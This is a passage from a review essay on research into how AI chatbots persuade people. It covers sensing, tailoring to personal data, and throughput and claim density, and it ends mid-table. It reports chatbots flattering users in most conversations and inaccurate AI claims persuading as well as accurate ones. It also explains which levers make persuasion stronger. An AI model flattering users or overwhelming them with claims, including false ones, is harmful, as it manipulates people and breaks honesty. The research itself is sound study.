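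### Persuading without finding out much

Rosenberg's loop assumes that the system senses what is going on in the other person. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. It knew how each proposal would affect three things, such as the speed of AI development, but the target knew only some of this. The persuader had to reveal some facts and hold back others, because a fully informed target would choose a different proposal.

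In the strictest version, the target was a simple program that decided only by its assigned values. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In the other versions, the target was a person who either played a role with assigned values or decided by their own. The persuader sometimes saw what the target knew and valued, and sometimes had to find out. The table gives the share of games in which the persuader succeeded:

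| Target | o3, had to find out | o3, could see | Humans, had to find out | Humans, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

o3 did no better against the program than a persuader who revealed facts at random. It asked too few useful questions and disclosed too much. The same habits worked against people. When people decided by their own values and o3 had to find out what these were, it asked about their knowledge or values only 0.6 times per game but revealed about five facts. People also helped by volunteering information, which the program never did.

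The 94% comes from only 18 games, and o3's advantage from seeing people's own values became uncertain when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. Newer models may also ask better questions. Even so, the results show that a chatbot can persuade people well without much of the sensing that Rosenberg described.

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes simple classifiers that could use a language model's internal activity as it processes a conversation to identify where persuasion succeeded or failed and to estimate the listener's personality. A developer could use such a classifier to help choose the next reply. But the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that chatbots already use this information to persuade, because a model's internal activity may contain information that the model doesn't use.

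### Voice

Speech could give a system more to react to, such as hesitation or an irritated tone. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken conversations about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 British participants either talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes or, in the control group, recorded their own views. The researchers told the model which position to hold but did not tell it to persuade. On an 11-point scale, it moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it held that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it held that one.

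The model also responded to people differently depending on which position it argued. It engaged with the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 25% when it argued the opposite, where it more often hedged or changed the subject. This fits the idea that answering a person's reasons is persuasive, but the model may have had better arguments for one side.

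In at least 87% of conversations in each group, the chatbot flattered people or softened its disagreement. People treated this way felt that the chatbot agreed with them more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change any more than other people's. Adapting to someone's feelings may therefore improve the conversation without making it more effective at changing their mind.

Frantzi and colleagues did not test whether hearing how someone speaks helps a system. The smaller voice experiment in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) did not test this either. In that experiment, 24 people talked with an AI persuader and shifted more than a control group, but software turned their speech into text for the persuader, which removed most of what a voice adds to the words.

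### Heart rate and pupils

There is very little direct evidence on how systems adapt to a person's bodily signals in real time. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be the only experiment so far that switched the sensing of these signals on and off during persuasion. It had 24 participants. There seems to be no comparable test with facial expressions.

Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size, and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes. They chose topics they had a clear opinion on, and GPT-4 Turbo argued the opposite in replies of no more than two sentences. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the last turn, and the person's resting averages for both. It also had instructions to infer the person's state,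 choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor these instructions. The headset looked and felt the same throughout.

During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot could receive these signals. They rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with sensing on and 2.33 with sensing off, a difference of 1.42 points. The researchers then told them about the sensing, and in the last two conversations the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance.

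Across all four conversations, people's attitudes also shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing on (53%) and 12 of 46 with sensing off (26%). In the remaining three, people started with a neutral opinion, so the chatbot had no opposing view to argue against. On average, sensing increased the shift by 0.57 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

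That average equals 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, almost as large as the effect of an entire conversation with a commercial model in the experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It would be surprising if heart rate and pupil size added that much. Small studies that detect an effect often overestimate it, and the confidence interval includes much smaller effects.

The cause of the difference is also unclear, because the chatbot with sensing had extra instructions as well as extra data. In a preliminary test, judges noticed adaptation to emotion in almost all replies when the model had both, in 15% when it had only the instructions and in 3% when it had only the data. The signals clearly changed what the model wrote, but this doesn't mean that it inferred the person's emotions correctly. Researchers could test whether accurate signals matter for persuasion by keeping the instructions,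 giving the chatbot somebody else's heart rate and checking whether it persuades just as well.

A change in style might explain the result. Without sensing, 92% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 68% with sensing. Participants may have preferred a chatbot that made more statements and asked fewer rhetorical questions. The effect of disclosure is also uncertain. Disclosure always came halfway through, so people may have rated the later conversations lower because they were tired or had used up their favourite topics.

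### Do bodily signals reveal emotions?

A racing heart can come from anger, excitement or climbing stairs. In *Take it Personally*, Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) tested how well a model could recognise intense emotions from a smartwatch's pulse sensor. They trained it on more than two million ten-second recordings from the daily lives of 22 people and tested it on 24 others, who had answered questions such as whether they had felt an intense emotion a few minutes earlier.

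The model did no better than simple guessing rules at identifying the feelings of people whose data it had not seen. The same system was good at detecting whether people were physically active, so the sensor was picking up useful information, but that information revealed little about how a new person felt.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FEEL*, reached a more favourable result with 19 collections of pulse and skin-conductance data. Their models classified people as calm or aroused and their feelings as pleasant or unpleasant. When the researchers trained models on one type of data and tested them on another, F1 scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. However, the labels in eight of the 19 collections came from the situation, so that people were counted as stressed during a stress test, for example. Kunc and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to recognise the test instead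 of the feeling. Even with a correct label of "aroused and unpleasant", a chatbot could not tell from the label whether the person was angry at its argument or worried that the argument was right.

Accuracy also varies greatly from person to person. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) reports on a system that used wearable sensors to detect stress and mental effort in 21 people. After adjusting for how common each state was, the system was right 98% of the time for one person and 45% of the time for another, slightly worse than a coin toss. A persuasive system that relied on such signals would adapt well to some users and at random to others, and might be unable to tell them apart.

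These studies cover pulse and skin signals, so they don't settle how well software can read faces or voices. They do suggest that collecting data on a person over a long period would help. Kunc and colleagues found that a person's own earlier data improved predictions more than other people's data did. But their participants had spent weeks reporting when they felt intense emotions, and a persuasive system would need to get that information some other way.

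## How much does tailoring to the individual add?

A tailored message can persuade someone just because it is a good argument, so the fair comparison is with an untailored message from the same persuader. Several well-known studies made a different comparison, which explains much of the apparent conflict in the evidence.

### When can tailoring help?

Tailoring helps only if different messages work best on different people. Suppose a campaign has two arguments for a new bus lane, and half of its audience are commuters and half are parents. The table gives invented effects in percentage points:

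| Argument | Commuters | Parents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter journeys | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Cleaner air | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Whichever works better on the group | 10 | 8 | 9 |

If the campaign doesn't tailor, its best choice is to tell everyone about shorter journeys, for an average effect of 8 points. Tailoring raises this to 9. In general:

gain from tailoring = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message

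If shorter journeys were the better argument for parents too, the gain would be zero, however much the campaign knew about its audience.

The campaign also has to know which group each person belongs to. If it mixed up the two groups completely, the average effect would fall to 5.5 points. It has to classify at least 71% of people correctly just to do as well as the single best argument. Inferred profiles don't always reach that accuracy. In Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT logs, for example, the model identified only half of the women as women.

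Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with American political advertisements in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They tried the advertisements on a sample of people, used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom, and compared this strategy with simpler ones, including showing everyone the single best message. When all the messages aimed at the same policy attitude, microtargeting outperformed the simpler strategies by an average of 70% or more. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policy issues, and the researchers found no further gain from targeting by more than one personal characteristic.

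### Messages matched to personality

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a stock of finished advertisements. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported four studies in which ChatGPT wrote messages about consumer products, politics and health to match people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), matched messages were generally more persuasive than unmatched or generic ones, even when people knew that an AI had written them. The effect varied by topic and was stronger for openness and extraversion than for other traits.

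These studies are the best evidence for tailoring messages to personality, but they relied heavily on people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was, which are a weak measure of opinion change. They also used measures such as how much people would pay for a product. Comparing matched with unmatched messages may also overstate the benefit of tailoring, because a message written for the opposite personality may do worse than a generic one.

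### Did personal data help GPT-4 win debates?

The most widely quoted result in favour of tailoring comes from live debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave each of 900 people a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. Each person then debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

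The researchers compared each type of opponent with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% increase therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the second effect. Dividing the odds ratio with the data (1.812) by the one without (1.219) gives about 1.487, so the data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%. The confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

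The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperformed the untailored version. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) attributed that P value to a calculation error and corrected it to 0.07. They now write that the comparison can't conclusively establish an additional advantage from personalisation. The correction doesn't affect the advantage over human debaters.

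Later papers often leave out this distinction. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, for example, attributes the 81.2% increase to GPT-4 "given access to personal information" but doesn't say that the increase is relative to human debaters who lacked that information. A reader could easily conclude that the access caused the whole increase.

The figure is also easy to misread because it is an increase in odds rather than probability. If *p* is the probability that someone ends up above a given level of agreement with the opponent, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% means odds of 1. An 81.2% increase raises the odds to 1.812 and the probability to 1.812/2.812, or 64%. Someone who took the 81.2% as an increase in probability would expect 91%. If the starting probability is 30%, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.78 and the probability rises to 44%.

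By the same conversion, tailoring with personal data would by itself raise a starting probability of 50% to about 60%. The confidence interval runs from 49% to 69%, so tailoring may have helped GPT-4 a lot or not at all.

Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, which is the odds figure in another form. The percentage excludes ties, so it doesn't mean GPT-4 won 64.4% of its debates.

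If tailoring did help, it probably worked through the choice of arguments, because the researchers found hardly any difference in style between GPT-4's debates with and without personal data. Giving human debaters the same data did not make them detectably more persuasive.

### Tailoring compared with training and prompting

Other studies compared tailored and untailored messages directly and found that tailoring added much less. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes. On average, these messages were no more effective than a well-crafted generic message, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*.

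The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 42,357 people in Britain. Some people took part more than once, making 76,977 participations in total. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked with a chatbot that argued for a set position, and rated the statements again. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its persuasion strategy and whether it had the participant's personal information.

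They tried three ways of tailoring:

- They put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the chatbot's instructions.
- They trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further items, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
- They gave the same information to the second model that picked the most promising of several draft replies.

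On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Untailored conversations moved people by 8.5 points, so tailoring made them about 5% more effective. None of the three methods added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes to the system mattered more:

| Change | Compared with | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Same system without it | 0.43 |
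| Ten times as much computing power in training | Current leading models (a projection) | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Instruction to be as persuasive as possible | 2.29 |
| Picking the most promising draft reply | Same Llama models without this selection | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o version of March 2025 | GPT-4o version of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The study's summary reports gains from training and prompting of "as much as 51% and 27% respectively". The 51% gain came from a small Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 to about 9 points when the researchers added a step that selected its replies. The 27% gain came from telling the chatbots to use facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, apparently because they made more factual claims.

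Two of the other strategies also fit the argument to the person. In deep canvassing, the chatbot first draws out the person's views at length. In moral reframing, it links its position to the person's moral values. Both did worse than simply instructing the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers caution that these strategies may work better when a human uses them, for example because people see AI as less empathetic.

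The 0.43-point gain is small but has some value. A campaign that already has the data can add it to the instructions with almost no effort, and the researchers note that small effects can be important at scale. The figure also excludes some of what a chatbot gains from knowing about a person. The experiment measured only the value of information beyond what came up in the conversation. Even an untailored chatbot could read and answer what the person typed, and someone arguing about a policy will often state their main objection.

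### What happens when the profile is wrong?

Donations are a stricter test than opinions because they cost people money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six social media posts from cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The researchers had sorted the participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Some posts addressed the reader's own group, and some addressed no specific group. Others were deliberately mismatched, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man saw posts written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. Humans wrote half of the posts each person saw, and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half.

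In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, the average tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one. Tailoring therefore increased donations by about a quarter of a cent per post, and this time wrong tailoring did not detectably reduce them.

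The researchers reused the AI's posts from the first experiment but recruited new human writers, who wrote tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. These writers may have understood their audience better. But the benefit of tailoring did not differ detectably between human and AI posts, so the difference between the experiments could also be due to chance.

People's ratings of the AI's posts were more consistent. In the second experiment, they rated the persuasiveness of tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7, generic posts at 4.94 and wrongly tailored posts at 4.55, and the first experiment showed the same pattern. Tailoring to a correct profile didn't raise ratings, and tailoring to a wrong one lowered them by about 0.4 points. Without the generic posts, the researchers would have seen only that tailored posts were rated higher than wrongly tailored ones, and might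 have credited tailoring with an advantage it didn't have.

Real systems would rarely get a profile this wrong, with gender, politics and religiosity all reversed. But they make some of the same errors, and a company may not find out when they do.

### Can tailoring put people off?

Even a correct profile can backfire if the system draws attention to it. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to imagine that a city planned a new flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. A chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated these risks. It gave everyone the same counterarguments, but the researchers varied how it presented them.

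In the contextualised version, the chatbot said it would base its explanations on the person's background, such as their job or hobby, and drew analogies from it. In the warm version, it praised the person's questions and added emojis. Some participants got both treatments, and others got neither.

The plain chatbot, with neither feature, was the most persuasive, though the chatbot with both was about as persuasive. When the chatbot used only contextualisation or only warmth, people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a scale from 0 to 100, than with the plain chatbot. The researchers suggest that references to someone's background may suit a warm assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one.

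A simpler possible explanation is that the contextualised answers were about 21 words longer, though the extra words contained analogies rather than evidence. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of contextualisation and warmth were no longer statistically significant. This doesn't rule the effects out, because the tailoring itself had changed the length. The study also tested only one, rather clumsy, kind of tailoring. A chatbot that chose the argument most relevant to a nurse without saying so might do better than one that told her it was explaining flood barriers in nursing terms.

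Tailoring made no detectable difference to what people decided. In each of the four versions, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Most of these experiments involved a single sitting, but chatbots with memory gather information about a user over time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a summary of its earlier conversations with the person, and another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and interests. The control group's chatbot started afresh each day.

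Participants clearly noticed the tailoring. Yet after five days the three groups did not differ detectably in how close they felt to the chatbot, how competent or useful they found it, or how much they regretted what they had told it. Closeness, perceived competence and usefulness grew over that time, including among people whose chatbot remembered nothing. Someone who saw only the group with memory could easily have credited memory with a change that came from repeated use.

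A few differences did appear. Over the five days, people whose chatbot remembered them disclosed increasingly more about themselves than the control group did, although they did not report doing so. The researchers counted an average of 3.34 disclosures with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a task about unusual uses for a household object, the memory group also accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones.

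On the first day, both groups with tailoring were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group. The researchers suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But personal knowledge can't explain the result for the chatbot with memory, which had nothing to remember that day and differed from the control chatbot only in its instructions. The researchers measured many outcomes and did not correct these exploratory findings for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

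The chatbot gave advice and had no position to argue for, so the experiment doesn't show whether memory makes a persuader more effective. But it suggests that memory could help indirectly, by leading people to disclose more information that a persuader could later use.

### Why do the results disagree?

Part of the disagreement comes from studies without an untailored comparison group. Yazan and colleagues describe a set of political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots tailored their answers to people's political preferences. Personalisation looked like the most effective strategy after the first three experiments, but when the researchers added an untailored comparison group in a fourth, they found no significant difference. In the experiments in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories, every persuasive conversation was tailored to the participant's own reasons,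 so the results don't show how much the tailoring contributed.

Other studies compare one tailored message with another. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) matched advertisements to people's personalities and found that people chose the AI-written version over the human-written one 51.1% of the time. This suggests that AI can tailor about as well as a copywriter, but because both advertisements were tailored, the study doesn't test whether tailoring is worth doing.

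*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders and found no overall difference. Only one of the 12 involved tailoring, and it came from the debates of Salvi and colleagues, so pooling the literature doesn't establish how much tailoring adds either.

Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. In the experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the estimate for tailoring had a margin of error of about 0.2 points. With 150 people in each group, as in the GPT-4 debates, the margin would have been more than 3 points, which is too wide to distinguish a gain of half a point from no gain.

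A strong generic argument may also leave little for tailoring to add. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its argument carefully, and knowing the opponent might have helped. The chatbots in the British experiments talked with people for nine minutes on average, which is long enough to try many arguments and find a persuasive one without knowing in advance which it is. This would explain why tailoring seemed to matter more in the debates, but neither study varied the length of the replies to test it.

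Some researchers blame the data used to tailor messages. Jacob Teeny, who worked on the personality-matched messages, argues that demographic information may be too broad to be useful. In his example, reported in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an advertiser shows a science-fiction fan a commercial for a fantasy film. The genres seem similar, but this fan can't stand dragons and elves. Values, beliefs and personality should allow a closer fit than age or gender.

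This is plausible, and it fits the favourable results for personality. But weak data can't fully explain the British results. There the chatbots had people's political ideology, their exact starting position and their reasons in their own words, and tailoring still added less than a point. Inaccurate profiles can't explain the results either, because the participants had supplied the information themselves. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues offer another explanation, that people differ less than expected in which political messages work on them. In the bus lane example, commuters and parents would both respond best to messages about shorter journeys.

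The results also depend on what researchers measure. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on how much they gave to charity. In the flood barrier study, tailoring affected people's confidence in the experts but not their decisions. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier long-term experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which access to past chats made people more likely to see an AI as a friend but had no effect on how appealing they found it or on their social and emotional health. Tailoring could therefore have little effect on political opinions and still change how people relate to a chatbot.

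The best estimate is that tailoring adds about half a percentage point to the effect of a single political conversation. Its effect in advertisements and appeals for money is less clear, since it has sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference.

### Months of intimate chat history

None of these experiments gave a persuader the kind of personal information that a long-term user has already given a chatbot. The British chatbots had questionnaire answers and a short written explanation. The chatbot with memory in the five-day study had summaries of less than two hours of conversation. A person who has used the same chatbot for a year may have told it about their debts, illnesses and quarrels, and about decisions they later regretted.

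Such a history could be more useful than a profile because it contains evidence of what has worked on this person before. A system might find that someone ignores statistics but changes their mind after hearing about a friend's bad experience. It could also choose when to make a suggestion, for example by recommending a loan on the day the person mentions an unpaid bill. The experiments on tailoring kept the timing and the topic fixed, so they could not measure this. They also provide little evidence about the newest models, which may be better at finding what matters in a long history. The models in the British experiments all date from before mid-2025.

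The gain may not be large. Extra data can't help much if the same message works best on nearly everyone. Much of a chat history is irrelevant, out of date or about somebody else, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, relevant facts about a user often failed to improve even ordinary answers. People may also resist persuasion when they realise how much of their data the system is using.

Researchers could measure this by recruiting volunteers to share their conversation histories and randomly assigning them to one of three versions of the same chatbot. One version would have the person's own history, one a stranger's history and one no history. Comparing the first two would show whether any gain came from knowing the person or just from having more material to talk about. The study would be hard to run ethically because participants would have to let a persuader use some of their most private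 conversations. A company that already stores these histories could run a similar comparison on its own product, and its users might not know.

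## How much do speed and volume add?

Tailoring adds only about half a percentage point to the persuasive effect of a political conversation, yet AI systems out-persuade people who argue professionally. The best evidence comes from four preregistered experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The researchers trace much of the AI's lead to throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time.

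### AI against skilled humans

Three of the experiments concerned British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or banning social media for under-16s. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table gives each group's effect compared with a neutral chat, in percentage points:

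| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the positions that everyone argued for. The canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations for good causes. The best persuaders in each of these three groups won up to £1,000.

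The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, in case a few people were far more persuasive than the average. The best human, a debater who had received extra coaching, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. For these estimates, the researchers adjusted extreme scores towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

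Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

These results apply to strangers who type to each other. The experiments did not test people who can draw on an existing relationship, such as a doctor messaging a patient or a friend messaging a friend. They also did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

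### Raising money

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a £1 bonus may tell us little about ordinary donations. Parting with 20 pence received a few minutes ago is much easier than signing up for £20 a month. Charity canvassers also don't usually work by typing. The result still shows that the AI's lead extends beyond answers on an opinion scale.

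This experiment doesn't show that the AI's lead came from speed or volume, because the researchers did not test a slower AI. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, including six that it had no instructions to use. One of these was helping people make a plan to give. Earlier research also found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions.

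### What happens when the AI has to slow down?

The debaters sent 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this mattered by trying to close the gap from both sides.

The researchers first trained 43 of the human debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw which of their own conversations had worked. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

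The researchers then restricted the AI to replies of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The comparison between the restricted and unrestricted AI is more informative than the tie with the debaters, because the two versions had the same task and differed mainly in how much and how fast they wrote. Limiting the AI to a person's length and speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points. This was less than a third of its total effect but all of its lead over the coached champion debaters, so the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as they were.

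The restrictions changed message length and delay together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Some summaries, such as Linch's, mention only the word limit. Short replies leave room for fewer arguments, but a wait of a minute and a half could also make people lose interest. Researchers would have to test long replies that arrive slowly and short replies that arrive at once to separate the two effects.

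*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied only the length of messages. Longer messages were generally more persuasive, though very long ones sometimes brought little extra benefit or added irrelevant material. The study tested persuasion on other AI models rather than on people, who can tire of reading.

Some of the humans' slowness came from the rules of the experiment. Participants couldn't paste text, a rule meant to prevent AI-generated replies, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send long replies much faster. Any well-organised human may therefore be able to gain part of the AI's advantage in throughput.

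### The reader sets the limit

The benefit of speed and volume depends on how fast people read. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. At those speeds, most people would need about 60 to 100 seconds to read one of the AI's replies.

The human debaters composed replies at about 34 words a minute. A person could read seven times as fast, so readers spent most of the time waiting, a delay the AI removed.

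A typical conversation in the policy experiments had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Six AI replies of average length come to about 1,760 words, which take more than seven minutes to read in full. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), points out that people can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion. The participants were paid for their attention, but someone who gets an unexpected political message can delete it after the first line without reading the other 280 words.

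### Counting claims

With its extra words, the unrestricted AI made more fact-checkable claims, about 37 per conversation compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Hackenburg and colleagues counted these claims with software and called the measure claim density. "Australia has banned social media for under-16s" is a fact-checkable claim, whereas "children deserve a childhood" is not.

Participants' ratings also suggest that information mattered. When the AI had to write short, slow replies, people rated both its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. They rated how well it understood them only about 7 points lower, and it seemed more human to them.

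Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those with higher claim density tended to be more persuasive. Differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation, the researchers found no clear remaining difference in persuasive effect between humans and the unrestricted AI.

This is strong evidence of a link, but the groups differed in many ways besides the number of claims. An R² based on 13 averages is also a poor guide to how well claim density predicts the outcome of a single conversation. Because the AI had instructions to rely on facts, the experiments didn't test how well another approach would have worked.

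The earlier "levers" experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which compared models, training methods and instructions, showed the same pattern. Across eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

Additional claims seem to have diminishing returns. At 0.30 points per claim, the restricted AI should have lost 7.5 points by leaving out 25 claims, but it lost only 4.2. A reader who has already seen 30 facts in favour of a policy is probably persuaded less by the next one than by the first.

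The coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which is harder to explain by the number of claims. Judging from the size of their improvement, the debaters seem to have made between four and five claims per conversation, compared with the AI's 12. They also had fewer exchanges. They may have chosen better claims or had some other skill that isn't reflected in the number of claims.

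Newer models may make more claims even with the same instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the levers experiments and some of the same issues. Its chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier work. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the comparison was not controlled.

### Why would more claims persuade?

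Hackenburg and colleagues do not establish how the persuasion works, and at least three explanations fit their results. Whether the persuasion is worrying depends heavily on which explanation is correct.

People may change their minds because they learn something. Someone who opposes a policy because they think it has never worked elsewhere has a good reason to reconsider when they read about three countries where it did. More claims would then be more persuasive because they contain more reasons and are more likely to include one that answers the person's own doubt. Stafford takes this view and considers the results good news for human reasonableness, since persuasion that needs evidence is limited by what someone can plausibly say about the world.

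People may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong or the speaker is an expert, without weighing each claim. Patients do something similar when a doctor lists several studies they will never read. This shortcut is sensible when claims take effort to collect, but it's less reliable with a system that can produce 30 for almost any position.

A third possibility is that the claims come too fast for people to examine. Olson, in *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*, compares the AI's method to the Gish gallop, a debating tactic in which the speaker makes so many points so quickly that an opponent can't answer them all, and the unanswered ones seem correct. A person in a chat can take as long as they like, but checking 37 claims would take far longer than the conversation.

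The explanations make different predictions. If people are learning, weak or irrelevant claims should add little, and people should later remember some of the facts that changed their minds. If they are treating the number of claims as a sign of quality, weak claims should work almost as well as strong ones. If they are overwhelmed, the same claims should persuade less when people have time and help to check them. Different explanations could be true for different people, or for the same person on different topics.

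### Does persuasion come at the cost of accuracy?

Stafford's optimism depends on the claims being true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart. The correlation between listeners' judgements and the fact-checking results was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

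The levers experiments provide more detail on how accuracy changes as systems become more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with a language model that could search the web, and tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But several changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate:

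| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
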